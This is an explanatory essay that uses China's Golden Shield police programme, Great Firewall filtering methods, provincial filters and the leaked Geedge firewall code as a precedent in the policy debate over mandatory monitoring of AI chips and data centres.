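# China's Golden Shield as a precedent for mandatory monitoring of AI compute

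## What the Golden Shield is and what it is compared with

The Golden Shield (in Chinese, *jindun gongcheng*) is a programme of China's national police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, to computerise policing and connect police stations. Work began in the late 1990s. The programme gave the police a shared network, national databases of residents, vehicles and criminal cases, and tools for monitoring the internet. Many people outside China use the name for Chinese internet censorship in general and confuse the programme with the Great Firewall, which filters traffic crossing China's border.

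Researchers and governments now debate whether to monitor the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The proposals would put monitoring in places comparable to those used by the Golden Shield: on the chips, on the links in data centres, at the cloud companies that rent out chips, or at the companies that offer models to the public. Few people on either side of the debate mention China, which has required monitoring inside its computing infrastructure for more than two decades, at a scale no other country matches. That is long enough to leave evidence of how such a requirement works out.

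### A police network first

Accounts differ by a few years on when the Golden Shield began. The China Story's *'Nailing Jello to a Wall'* puts the start in the mid-1990s. Garden Networks, in *Breaking Through the "Golden Shield"* (2004), gives 1998, with completion planned for 2006. The gap may just be the time between planning and launch. Garden Networks is a partisan source, a volunteer group that wrote software to get around Chinese blocking, but it quotes the ministry's description of the aim, which was to build a communication network and information system that would make the police more capable and efficient. In September 2002 Li Runsen, the ministry's technology director, told police from across the country that the programme would create "an electronic police system", including "a powerful team of cyber police".

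Some of the programme's local work was mundane. The official history of Hepu, a county in southern China, has a chapter on the programme, *第十六章 金盾工程* ("Chapter 16: The Golden Shield Project"). The county police opened an emergency call desk in October 1998 and set up a local computer network in April 2003. In 2004 they leased 41 fibre lines from China Telecom, bought computers, scanners and fingerprint readers, and connected all 58 of their units to the national police network. At the end of that year they merged the police, fire and traffic emergency lines into one desk. Most police forces were doing something similar at the time, and much of the programme's money presumably went on such work.

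The network was nearly complete nationwide by 2011. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *China*, a 2014 background paper for officials who decide refugee claims, cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that the network reached 3,361 county bureaus and more than 70,000 local stations, or 99% of the local total. An undated page from the ministry lists eight databases open to every police unit, including a national population database. Police could also look up household registration, border crossings, road traffic and criminal investigations. Banks had come to rely on the data too, making an average of eight million identity checks a day through a shared network, according to Xinhua. These are the state's figures about its own project, and the board found nothing to corroborate them.

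Critics saw another purpose early on. Greg Walton, a researcher for the Montreal human rights centre Rights & Democracy, wrote in the centre's *China's Golden Shield* (2001) that the ultimate aim was to "integrate a gigantic online database with an all-encompassing surveillance network", including speech and face recognition, cameras, smart cards and credit records. Garden Networks gives a more specific explanation. Before the Golden Shield, censors mostly blocked the addresses of certain foreign websites. Users learned to reach those sites through proxy servers, which are computers abroad that fetch pages for them, and the authorities' loss of control became "the driving force" behind the project.

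The two accounts can be reconciled. The ministry most likely built a general police system, and monitoring the internet was one of its uses. Walton wrote before most of the system existed, so his sentence is better evidence of what planners and vendors were discussing than of what the police later had. Garden Networks explains why internet monitoring grew more elaborate, but a wish to stop proxy servers hardly explains fingerprint readers in Hepu. This matters for the comparison with AI because information collected for one purpose entered a system that already served many others.

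Foreign companies supplied much of the equipment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), about 300 companies from sixteen countries, including Cisco, Motorola and Siemens, attended a Beijing trade show in November 2000 that helped lay the groundwork for the Golden Shield. Cisco said it sold the same technology to everyone and could not control its use. This defence has some merit, but it is not very reassuring, because an ordinary security feature can also be used for censorship. *Internet Filtering in China in 2004-2005* (2005), by the OpenNet Initiative, a group of university researchers who tested filtering around the world, noted that Cisco had published instructions for blocking a computer worm by matching a piece of text in web addresses. An operator could replace the worm's text with "falun", and the same router would block web addresses that mention Falun Gong, a banned spiritual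 movement.

### The Great Firewall, and who runs it

The Great Firewall is narrower in scope than the Golden Shield. It inspects traffic entering or leaving China and disrupts connections to forbidden material. Batke and Edelson, an editor at the magazine ChinaFile and a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describe the firewall in *The Locknet* (2025) as hundreds or perhaps thousands of independent devices. They stress that traffic within China, such as a message from Guangzhou to Shanghai, does not pass through it.

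Published sources disagree about how the two systems relate, partly because official data on either system are unavailable and writers have had to infer how they are organised. The Canadian board collected the competing usages. Some of its sources, including the *Sydney Morning Herald* and a professor at the University of Hong Kong, used "Golden Shield" for the censorship system alone, as another name for the Great Firewall. *The Economist* treated them as separate systems, while *The New York Times* described the firewall as one of several components of the Golden Shield. A database of household registrations and a device that breaks connections at the border have different functions, whichever office pays for them, so it is clearer to keep "Golden Shield" for the police programme and "Great Firewall" for the border filter.

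Sources differ on who operates the filter. The China Project's *Inside China's ever-evolving censorship apparatus* names a bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, working under the Golden Shield. *Great Firewall*, a Wikipedia article archived in 2022, names the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and dates its role from 2013. Both could be right for different years. Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace* describes an earlier police unit for the internet and says that the Cyberspace Administration has been the dominant regulator since 2014. But the regulator that writes the rules does not necessarily run the equipment. Experiments from abroad can show in detail how the filter behaves, but, as Batke and Edelson acknowledge in *Censorship*, they cannot show who pays for the equipment or maintains it. They do show that devices on different companies' networks carry the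 same lists of banned domains, which suggests fairly direct central control of the lists.

### Where China monitors

Computers send data over the internet in small pieces called packets. Each packet has a header, which contains the addresses of the sender and recipient, and a payload, which contains a piece of the content. Packets go first to the user's internet provider and then along high-capacity cables called backbones. At each junction, a machine called a router reads the header and forwards the packet. To enter or leave a country, packets must cross an international gateway, the physical point where that country's network connects to the rest of the world.

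China has few gateways for its size. Batke and Edelson's *Internet 101* counts 10 submarine cables as of 2018, compared with 23 for Japan and 80 for the United States. Five state-owned providers administer the gateways, and *Network-Level Censorship*, also by Batke and Edelson, cites a 2018 study in which two providers controlled more than 90% of the paths into and out of the country. This makes the gateways a chokepoint, a place that most of a flow must pass through, so monitoring it covers most of the flow. Devices called middleboxes, located near the gateways, inspect traffic between sender and receiver, usually by reading a copy while the original travels on.

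Since the gateways miss domestic traffic, the state also monitors inside data centres and companies. Chat services, social networks and other businesses that host content in China must check what their users post and remove what the rules forbid. Website owners must also keep user records for 60 days and give them to the authorities on request, according to a Freedom House report that the Canadian board cites. The companies do most of this monitoring, using their own staff and software, because their licences depend on it.

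The remaining place is the police databases, which carry no internet traffic. Officials can use them to trace an account or identity number to a person, with real-name registration rules linking accounts to people. How much an officer can see is uncertain. The economist He Qinglian, a critic of the government, wrote in 2010 that police could scan someone's identity card and retrieve their family background, political leanings and at least 60 days of emails. The ministry's own list of databases is much more limited, covering the household, border, traffic and criminal records described above. Even these records make it much easier to identify the person behind an anonymous-looking account once a company has recorded who opened it.

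### What there is to monitor in AI

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. The chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies connect thousands of them into a cluster, or hundreds of thousands for the largest projects. The links within a cluster are much faster than ordinary internet connections because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results.

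A job that runs on this hardware is called a workload. The two main kinds are training and inference, and the same chips can do either. A model is a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. Inference is the use of the model afterwards, when a user sends a request and the chips calculate an answer. A big training run has usually occupied many closely connected chips for weeks or months, while inference consists of many short jobs that a company can spread over different sites.

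The public uses AI chips through two kinds of company. A compute provider, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business, rents out chips. It knows who the customer is, how many chips they use and for how long, but it may know little about what the chips are computing. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, offers a model to users and can see what they ask and what the model answers. Google is both a compute provider and a model provider, so it can see both kinds of information.

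Mandatory monitoring of AI compute corresponds only loosely to the Chinese system. Chips and data-centre links would take the position of the gateways, since every workload has to run through them. Cloud and model companies would correspond to the Chinese platforms, and a government register of chips, customers and large training runs would be the closest equivalent to the police databases. The comparison with the gateways sounds the most natural but is the weakest, because a packet must carry a readable address for routers to deliver it, while a chip can run a calculation without any label identifying its purpose.

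### Hooks and reports

A monitoring hook is a point that the law requires someone to build into a system, where a party other than the system's owner or user can observe or block what passes through. The legal requirement is part of the definition, so a cloud company that measures its customers' use only to bill them has not built a hook. It would have one if a statute gave a regulator its own connection to the meter. A law could grant the power to observe without the power to block.

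The timing of the outside party's access matters a lot. With live access, it sees activity as it happens, without having to ask the operator each time. For example, Garden Networks describes compulsory software in Chinese internet cafés in the early 2000s that was supplied or approved by the police, monitored every computer in the café, and connected directly to the police network. With periodic reporting, the operator keeps the records and sends a summary on a schedule or when something crosses a threshold. The 60-day rule for Chinese websites falls between the two, since the company keeps the records until an official asks for them.

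For AI compute, live access might mean a connection that lets an inspector watch a cluster's activity, or a chip that stops working when a regulator withdraws permission. A reporting rule might require a cloud company to file a list, every few months, of customers who rented more than a certain number of chips. Live access is faster and relies less on the operator's honesty, but anyone who takes it over gets the same view and possibly the same off switch. A report exposes much less, but it arrives after the event and depends on the company to write it truthfully. People who favour "monitoring" can mean either, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to the other.

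### Three positions on monitoring AI compute

Some researchers want to monitor AI hardware. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and large clusters are hard to hide, so governments could track where chips are and check what big data centres do with them. Monitoring is most attractive between rival states, which have no reason to trust what each other's companies say. The case for monitoring depends on whether the important computing happens in a manageable number of places and whether a monitor can tell a forbidden workload from a permitted one.

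Other proposals would monitor compute through companies rather than through the chips. Cloud providers already know their customers and model providers already see the requests, so the law could require them to verify identities, keep records and report dangerous activity. This needs little new technology, but it depends on companies cooperating and covers only workloads that pass through a company the law can reach.

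The third position is that governments should mandate no access, either on the chips or at the companies. Its defenders may accept that AI can do harm, but they object that a compulsory point of access becomes a target for intruders as soon as it exists, and that the officials who control it can later use it for things its designers never intended.

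## How filtering at China's network gateways works

State-owned providers run China's few international gateways, so the government can install filtering equipment there, or order the providers to, without persuading a private owner. How much traffic the equipment can inspect depends on how Chinese networks connect to foreign ones. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, such as those of universities and internet providers, which pass packets to one another. A packet from abroad can enter China only through a network with a direct foreign connection.

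Leyba, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *Borders and Gateways*, measured how concentrated these connections are. For each network on a country's border, they calculated the share of the country's international paths that pass through it. They then scored the country 1/j, where j is the smallest number of border networks that together cover more than 90% of the paths. China scored 1/2 in 2018, which is the source of the estimate of two dominant providers. One of the two alone covered more than 80% of the paths, while the top network in the United States, Brazil or Russia covered only about 10%. China's connections had also become much more concentrated since 2009, even as the internet grew.

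These figures come from a simulation that used known business relationships between networks to predict the route between each pair. Real operators sometimes choose different routes. The simulation also gives every path the same weight, however much data it carries, so 90% of paths may not carry 90% of traffic. Neither problem is likely to eliminate the gap between China and the other large countries, because the gap is so wide.

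Having few border networks makes filtering cheaper, but a government can censor without that advantage. Russia has many border networks and still restricts its internet heavily. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) notes that Russia and India send blocking orders to regional providers, which carry them out in different ways and with inconsistent results. China's filtering was similarly divided in the late 1990s, when it had dozens of independent providers and each kept its own list of forbidden sites alongside the national one.

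Because the state controls the connections, it can also shut them off. After violence in the western region of Xinjiang in 2009, the government cut the region off from the rest of the internet for about ten months, leaving most people there with only a few official local websites. The everyday filter has to be more selective because Chinese businesses and universities need foreign connections.

### Four ways to stop a connection

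To load a foreign web page, a user's computer finds the site's numerical address, connects to it, and sends the name of the site and page it needs. The Chinese filter can interfere at each step. Researchers can test the filter from abroad because it mostly reacts to forbidden material whether that material is entering or leaving China.

The oldest method is IP blocking, which uses the numerical address (IP address) in a packet's header. A router near the border learns foreign routes from the international gateway, which its operators have loaded with a list of forbidden addresses. For these addresses, the gateway returns false information that makes the destination look unreachable, so the router discards the packet. This costs little because the routers are already there. A 2019 study cited by Batke and Edelson found that China was blocking nearly 40,000 of the million most popular websites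 this way. But many small websites share an address with other customers of the same hosting company, so blocking one site can cut off the others too.

The second method is to forge answers from the domain name system (DNS), which converts names such as nytimes.com into numerical addresses. A user's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses and stores recent answers. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers until it reaches one that holds the site's address, and for an American site that server is usually abroad. DNS queries are unencrypted by default, so a device near the border can read the name. If the name is on its blocklist, the device sends back a wrong address. The resolver passes this address on to the user and stores it for the next person who looks up the site.

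China has probably forged DNS answers since 2002, and by 2024 it was doing so for nearly 1.1 million domain names. Its rules used to match domain names too broadly. According to Batke and Edelson, the rule against torproject.com also blocked the unrelated mentorproject.com until the operators corrected this kind of mistake. Forged answers can also affect people outside China. If a Vietnamese resolver's query to an American server crosses Chinese routers, the resolver can receive a forged address, store it and pass it on to its users. A 2012 study estimated that 26% of 43,000 resolvers tested outside China might be affected in this way.

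*Triplet Censors* (Anonymous, Niaki et al.) studied forged DNS answers by sending queries from the United States to a machine in China that ran no DNS service, so any answer had to be a forgery. Over nine months from September 2019, 2.8 billion queries drew 119.6 million forged answers, sometimes several to one query. Small differences in format showed that three separate systems produced the forgeries, one of which handled only 88 domains, mostly Google's. Their response delays were within 0.2 milliseconds of each other more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the systems were in the same place. The experiment could not show why the operators used three.

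The third method interrupts a connection that has already opened. In HTTP, the older, unencrypted web protocol, the user's request shows both the site and the page. In an example from Batke and Edelson, a user in Guangdong requests an invented page, cnbc.com/falungong.html. The site is not on the blocklist, but the page's address contains a forbidden term. The device sends reset packets, the standard signal for closing a connection, to both the user's computer and the foreign server. Each packet carries the other side's address as its sender, so both computers close the connection as they would after a genuine reset.

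The device then resets any new connection between the same two computers for about 90 seconds. To the user, the site seems unreliable, and Batke and Edelson think this teaches people to stop trying. They also cite a 2021 study in which the filter checked requests containing the English word "search" against a longer list of forbidden terms. The filter once checked the text of pages coming back from abroad too, but the operators appear to have largely stopped this by 2009, probably because pages are long and their packets may arrive by different routes. Most filtering now depends on a connection's destination rather than its contents.

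The fourth method filters encrypted traffic by site name. Most websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts both the request and the page. However, one server often hosts many sites at the same address, so the browser has to send the site's name before encryption begins, in a field called the server name indication (SNI). A 2017 study found no sign that China was filtering HTTPS traffic, but by 2019 China had devices that read the SNI and reset connections to forbidden sites. This method is less precise than the HTTP filter because the devices can read the site's name but not the page, so the censors must block the whole site or none of it.

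Engineers then developed a way to encrypt the SNI too. By mid-2020 China was blocking every connection that used it, whatever the destination. Few websites had adopted the technology, so blocking it did little economic damage. The decision would have been much harder if half the world's websites had depended on it.

### Why most devices inspect copies

The devices that forge DNS answers and send resets are usually on-path, meaning that they read copies of the traffic. An in-path device sits on the cable itself, so every packet has to pass through it and it can drop the forbidden ones. This makes in-path filtering the more powerful method.

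An in-path device is also more expensive, because it has to keep up with all the traffic on its cable at the busiest time of day. If it is slow, it slows everyone's connection, including the great majority that carry nothing forbidden. An on-path device inspects copies of the traffic, so it delays nobody if it is slow, and the internet keeps working if it fails. *Hold-On*, by Duan, Weaver and colleagues, adds that censors find on-path systems easier to install and better able to cope with heavy load or a breakdown. It also mentions that the American cable company Comcast chose to work on-path when it disrupted file-sharing traffic, even though its devices could have worked in-path.

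The drawback of an on-path device is that it cannot block packets, so the user's first packets still leave the country and the foreign server's reply still arrives. The method depends on the forged packets arriving before the real reply and on the computers at both ends following standard internet protocols.

China does use in-path devices where the censors seem to think the expense worthwhile. One such system drops connections to a short list of sites, most of them belonging to providers of tools for getting around the filter. Another helps to block encrypted SNI. Since April 2024, a third has handled QUIC, a newer protocol that encrypts the first packet of a connection in a way that an observer can undo. The device has to hold the traffic while it decrypts that packet, reads the site's name and decides whether to drop the packet. It stops about half or more of the forbidden connections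 in the middle of the night, when there is little traffic, but misses the vast majority during the day. Anyone designing a monitor for the links inside an AI data centre would face the same choice. Chips in a cluster constantly wait for each other's results, so a slow in-path device could delay the whole job.

None of these methods is fully effective. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (2026) describes how people have found ways around the censorship for as long as it has existed, often with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's real destination. The authorities have responded by making these tools harder to get. Outsiders also now find it harder to estimate how many people still use them.

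### A race from Shanghai

On-path filtering works because the border is closer to the user than the foreign server is, so a forged answer can arrive before the real one. Suppose a resolver in Shanghai asks a server in California for the address of a blocked American website. Suppose also that the filtering device is 200 kilometres away by cable, the American server is 10,000 kilometres away, and the device takes two milliseconds to check its list and write a forged answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the forged answer arrives after about 4 milliseconds and the real one after about 100.

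| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The resolver in Shanghai sends its query. |
| 1 ms | The query reaches the border. A copy goes to the filtering device and the original continues to California. |
| 3 ms | The device sends its forged answer. |
| 4 ms | The forged answer reaches the resolver, which accepts it and stops waiting. |
| 50 ms | The original query reaches the server in California, which sends the true answer. |
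| 100 ms | The true answer reaches Shanghai, and the resolver ignores it. |

The forged answer arrives 96 milliseconds before the real one. The device could have taken almost 98 milliseconds to produce it and still been first, so the censors can use fairly cheap equipment. The margin is smaller when the server is closer. If the server were in Hong Kong, about 1,200 kilometres from Shanghai, the real answer could arrive in 12 milliseconds.

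Real delays are longer on both sides, because cables do not run straight and every router adds time. Duan and colleagues collected about 100,000 queries and their answers over nine days from inside a censored network. Most of the forged answers arrived much earlier than the genuine ones. Their explanatory diagram shows forged answers arriving after 10 and 50 milliseconds and the genuine answer after 250.

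Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, timed forged resets, which also have to arrive before the genuine reply. In Zhengzhou, the capital of the inland province of Henan, the first reset from the national filter took 18 milliseconds on average, which would easily beat a reply from California. But the slowest took 445 milliseconds, by which time a genuine reply would normally have arrived. Occasional failures probably don't matter much to the censors, who only need the filter to work often enough that most people give up.

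### Where the filters were in 2011

A filtering device can be close to the border in network terms and still be far inside the country. *Internet Censorship in China* (Xu, Mao and Halderman, 2011) provided the first detailed map of the filter's locations that covered all of China's provinces. Earlier researchers had tested popular websites, which are mostly in a few big cities. Xu and colleagues chose 1,594 websites spread across every province, including those of provincial governments, universities and local branches of the internet providers.

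The researchers located the filter using a counter that every packet carries. Each router on the way reduces the counter by one, and the router where it reaches zero discards the packet and normally returns a notice with its own address. The researchers first sent each website a request containing the word "falun", which triggered the filter and caused it to reset all traffic between the same two computers for a period. During that period, they sent packets with the counter set to one, two, three and so on. A reset meant that a packet had reached the filter, and the notice from the router that discarded the packet showed where the filter was.

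Researchers found filtering devices attached to 495 router interfaces, the points where cables connect to a router. Of these, 481 were in networks with a direct foreign connection and 14 were in purely domestic ones. The largest border network, China Telecom's CHINANET, covered most of the country, so its filters could be well inside the border. CHINANET had 79% of all the filtering interfaces. In its main network, only 49 of 374 filtering interfaces were on the national backbone. Almost all the others belonged to provincial branches, with 84 in Guangdong alone.

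The second-largest provider, CNCGROUP, now part of China Unicom, filtered mainly on its backbone. Of the 82 filtering interfaces in its main network, 74 were there, within a few routers of the border. Xu and colleagues thought traffic volume might partly explain the difference between the two providers. CHINANET had almost twice as much international capacity, and filtering all of it on the backbone could have created a bottleneck.

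The map shows that the two largest providers could enforce the same national policy with quite different layouts. It is old, and it counts connection points, so it cannot show how many machines China had. Xu and colleagues also pointed out that devices in provincial networks could inspect traffic between provinces, but they had no evidence that anyone was using them for this.

### A second filter in Henan

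In August 2023, internet users in Henan began reporting that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu and colleagues rented servers in the province and found a second filter there, between users and the national filter.

To identify filtering in Henan separate from the national filter, researchers had to be sure that any reset they received was forged. They set up servers that accepted connections but never sent data back, and they stopped their own machines from sending resets, so any reset that arrived must have come from a device in between. They connected from Henan to servers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to keep the traffic inside China and away from the national filter. They still received resets when a connection named certain websites.

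Like the national filter, the Henan filter works on copies of the traffic and reads the site's name in both HTTP and HTTPS connections. Its design is otherwise simpler. It sends a single reset, only to the user's side, while the national filter sends resets to both ends. It doesn't keep blocking the same two computers afterwards. It checks only traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China, so researchers abroad could never have found it with their usual tests. Its flaws may let most of the targeted connections through.

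The provincial filter's resets took 2.8 milliseconds on average, against 18 for the national filter, which puts the provincial device much closer to the user. A counter test like the one from 2011 showed that it was five routers away, in China Unicom's provincial network, while the national filter was seven routers away, on Unicom's backbone. Xu and colleagues had found most of Unicom's filtering devices on the backbone in 2011, so the national layout on that network may not have changed much.

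The Henan filter blocks far more domains than the national filter. Wu and colleagues tested 227 million domain names once a week from December 2023 to March 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024. Over that time the Henan filter blocked 4,196,532 domains and the national filter blocked 741,542. Both filters blocked only 479,247 of the same domains, about 11% of Henan's total.

The total for Henan is somewhat misleading, because much of it comes from very broad rules that someone kept adding and removing. On a few days in early 2024, for example, the filter blocked all 5,334 Australian commercial domains (.com.au) in a daily test of popular sites. In those tests, blocks in Henan lasted 36 days on average, compared with 174 days for national blocks. By March 2025, the Henan list was no longer much larger than the national one.

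The lists also differ in subject. In a sample of popular sites from the winter of 2023–24, the largest categories were business and computing on Henan's list, and pornography and news on the national list. Henan also blocked the websites of several American state governments, including Texas, which the national filter did not. Wu and colleagues suggest a link between Henan's filtering and a local banking scandal that led to mass protests in 2022. The scandal could explain an interest in business news, but probably not the blocks on state government websites.

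### What Henan shows about central control

Earlier evidence, such as shared lists of banned domains, pointed to a uniform national system. Wu and colleagues found more support for this in July 2024, when they tested 10,000 popular domains from seven Chinese cities. In each city, the national filter blocked about 479 of the domains. Only Zhengzhou also had a local filter.

Central control of the national list seems intact, but it did not prevent a second list from appearing behind it. Once a provider's network has places where a device can read passing traffic, another authority can add its own device with its own rules. The Henan filter was still running when the measurements ended, so the central government either approved of it or tolerated it for at least a year and a half.

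It is less clear who was responsible for the filter. Wu and colleagues see it as a sign that local authorities are gaining more control, which is the most natural reading, but their measurements cannot show whether the provincial government ordered it, the provider chose to install it, or Beijing was running a trial in one province. In Henan, they tested only China Unicom's network, though users report that other providers there also filter, with different equipment. They found no local filter in the other six cities, but they had only one cloud company's servers to test from.

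Network engineers interviewed for Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* say that regional filtering extends beyond Henan. One engineer in neighbouring Hebei says that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang have had similar systems for at least four years. Nobody has confirmed this by measurement, and the article misreports the study by saying that the Henan filter also blocks incoming traffic. Its sources offer a believable explanation for the size of the Henan list, which is that local officials are unsure what their superiors want and block too much because they expect blame for blocking too little. An official in that position could easily decide to block all of Australia's commercial websites to avoid the risk.

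## How China monitors inside data centres and companies

The border filter misses domestic traffic, so the government monitors that traffic through companies. Data centres and network operators must run a monitoring system that connects to the regulator's system, and apps and websites must check what their users post. The rules for AI chatbots developed from the requirements for apps and websites.

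### The industry ministry's system

China's telecommunications regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), requires data centres, internet access providers, and content-delivery networks to run what it calls an "information security management system". (A content-delivery network stores copies of websites close to users so that pages load faster.) The rule also covers cloud companies, because the ministry treats cloud services as a type of data-centre business.

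*MIIT Regulates Internet Information Security Management Systems*, a summary by USITO, an association of American technology companies in China, describes three tiers of systems. The ministry has one, the communications administration in each province has another, and at the bottom each company builds or rents one for its own network.

Technical standards keep the tiers compatible. YD/T 2248 specifies what a company's system must be able to do, and YD/T 2405 specifies the interface. MIIT has specified such systems since 2011, when it issued the first version of YD/T 2248, *Technical standard of information security management system for internet data center*. It has extended the standards to newer services as these became important. MIIT (2016) set requirements for content-delivery networks, and MIIT's *Interface specification for information security management of Internet resource collaboration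 service* (2017) covers cloud companies.

For content-delivery networks, MIIT's standards specify the functions of the link to the regulator, how the two sides communicate and the format of the data. MIIT's *Test specifications of information security management system and interface* (2017) gives test methods and test cases for data centres and access providers. With a common interface, provincial officials don't have to learn a different system for every company, and a company can presumably choose its own supplier as long as the equipment passes the tests.

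### From a request to a name

Suppose officials at Guangdong province's communications administration want to know who visited a website on a server in Shenzhen one evening. The company that runs the data centre has to keep an access log in its own system. The log normally records each visitor's IP address, the server they reached and the time. The officials ask for that evening's entries, an employee with the right permissions searches for them, and the company has two hours to hand them over.

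Companies and regulators must log what their staff do in the system, including searches. They must audit these logs regularly and keep the logs and audit results for at least six months. If someone later suspects an employee of looking up a neighbour, the logs should show whether they did.

The officials now have a list of IP addresses but no names. They would have to ask the visitors' internet providers which customers were using those addresses at the time. The providers should know because of real-name registration, and the police can then look up the customers in their own databases.

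The two-hour deadline implies that officials don't normally search a company's access logs themselves, since they would hardly need a deadline if they could. For logs, the system works more like reporting on demand than live access. But two hours leaves a company almost no time to consult a lawyer or question the request. The ministry's rules also cover illegal websites and other illegal information. Regulators may have a more direct role there, because they could use a standard interface to send one instruction to every data centre in a province.

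According to USITO, a request must be lawful and can come from "relevant departments", a common phrase in Chinese law that leaves the list of agencies open. The rules are based partly on the Anti-Terrorism Law and the National Security Law, so these departments very likely include the police. The audits offer reasonable protection against a curious employee but much less against an official who makes lawful but excessive requests, because each search would look proper in the log.

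### AI training under the same rules

The ministry has begun to mention AI companies, which also use data centres. MIIT's *Circular on Strengthening the Protection of the Security of Customer Data* (2025) tells data centres to protect customers' data, including datasets used to train models. The attached guidance counts model training and the scheduling of computing power as data-centre services, alongside server rental and data storage. A Chinese company that rents out AI chips therefore seems to have the same monitoring duties as one that hosts websites.

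Those duties concern websites, illegal information and access logs, so officials can learn little from them about a workload. If a customer connected to a cluster of AI chips every day for six weeks, the access log would look much the same whether the customer was training a chatbot or a weather model. The 2025 guidance treats training data mainly as property to protect. It warns data centres about theft, unclear divisions of responsibility, and flaws or backdoors in the equipment they supply. China already regulates its compute providers, but the ministry designed those rules to control content.

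### Inside the Tiangou gateway

Researchers had to work out how the border filter operates by sending it traffic and watching the response, but for one family of Chinese filtering equipment they now have the manufacturer's files. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of material from Geedge Networks, a Chinese network security company, and the MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appeared online. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history. A single archive of software packages takes up about 500 gigabytes, and the rest includes source code, work logs and internal messages.

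Geedge has close ties to the people who built the border filter. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of the Great Firewall, and many of its developers came from the MESA Lab. Its main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a package of hardware and software that inspects and records traffic and blocks whatever the customer's rules forbid.

Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) gives the clearest account of where the gateway sits. Justice For Myanmar is an activist group opposed to the country's military government, but its account relies on Geedge's own network diagrams. One diagram shows a data centre in Yangon belonging to Frontiir, a large internet provider. A device called an optical bypass protector taps the optical fibre that brings traffic into the data centre and copies the traffic to Geedge's machines, which analyse and filter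 it and send records to a separate group of servers for later searches. Government staff can operate the equipment from elsewhere through a private management network.

The gateway's hardware suggests that it can work in-path, with traffic running through it, as well as on-path, where it only reads copies, like most of the border filter. Its bypass protector is most useful in-path, because it can carry traffic past a machine that fails. An incident in April 2024 also suggests in-path use, since a device that only reads copies shouldn't disrupt a link. Mytel, a mobile operator partly owned by the military, had disruptions on links connected to the project, and its engineers removed some of the links from the bypass protector without warning. The leaked timeline records a loss of control over traffic management, followed by a meeting with government staff at Mytel's offices the next day.

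The Mytel incident also shows that a company's engineers can unplug monitoring equipment installed on its premises. Mytel's engineers apparently did so just to get their network working again. An inspector who puts a monitor in an AI company's data centre would have to notice quickly that it had been unplugged and decide whether the company was fixing a fault or evading monitoring.

### How the gateway matches traffic to rules

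Ablove, Walker and colleagues built a working copy of the gateway from the leaked code and used it to study which protocols the gateway can read and how its operators write blocking rules (*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, 2026).

To apply a rule, the gateway first has to extract information from the stream of packets. A capture program passes the packets to an inspection engine called SAPP, which uses plug-ins to interpret different protocols. For a web connection, the extracted information might be the site's name. A separate program, MAAT, compares this information with the customer's rules. The gateway then applies the matching policy, which may block the connection or send it through a proxy for closer inspection.

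One installation had more than 500,000 rules for domain names and 400,000 for IP addresses, according to *MAAT / maatframe* by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. Lantern's *Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG)* describes engineers searching the live rules by number to find out why a block wasn't working. Lantern extracted these notes from the leaked files by machine, so they may contain mistakes.

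VPNs are harder to match because they hide the user's destination. However, a VPN program's traffic often has recognisable patterns, such as the size and order of its first packets, which can serve as a signature. During a demonstration in Myanmar in July 2022, Geedge staff recorded the traffic of VPN programs, loaded the signatures into the gateway and used them to block 12 VPNs. The company advertises rules for more than 1,000 applications.

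Geedge also advertises that it can decrypt web traffic. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) lists intercepting encrypted connections as one of the gateway's main functions. In the usual form of this technique, the gateway poses as the website to the user and as the user to the website. The user's device has to accept the gateway's security certificate, and an ordinary browser normally shows a warning if it doesn't trust the issuer. When decryption fails, the gateway can still record which services someone uses, when they use them, and how much data they exchange.

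The gateway's operators use a central screen to write rules, view events, search records and produce reports. They can follow an individual subscriber's traffic live and, on mobile networks, locate the phone by the mast it is using. A companion product, Cyber Narrator, helps them find the addresses of proxy servers that are not yet blocked.

The code is worse than the list of features suggests. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* quotes the researchers' complaints about temporary fixes that became permanent and code copied from several sources. In one case, an update to the database of applications made the inspection engine restart. Geedge's customers seem to have bought a powerful product that needs a lot of maintenance.

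The leak also helps to explain the border filter. The earlier study of forged DNS answers found three separate systems producing them. The Tiangou gateway's code matches the behaviour of one, including quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads packets. This is strong evidence of shared code, though it doesn't prove that China uses the same commercial product at its border. The other two systems presumably have different makers, or at least different software.

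Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, used the leak to check how well outsiders had been measuring censorship. They extracted 6.9 million domain names from the files and tested them from five locations. Of the blocked names, 298,955 (93.7%) were missing from both of the lists that researchers most often use for such tests. Studies that relied on those lists therefore missed many blocked sites, most of them probably obscure.

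### Myanmar and the other customers

Myanmar's military took power in February 2021, and Geedge began a trial there in June 2022. Its technicians installed equipment at the state telecoms operator and the government's National Cyber Security Center. They trained the centre's staff and took them through 18 test cases, showing them how to block paid VPNs, slow YouTube and control voice calls on the messaging app Viber. A draft contract followed in March 2023, and the government bought software licences in April 2024. At the end of May 2024, VPNs stopped working for people across the country.

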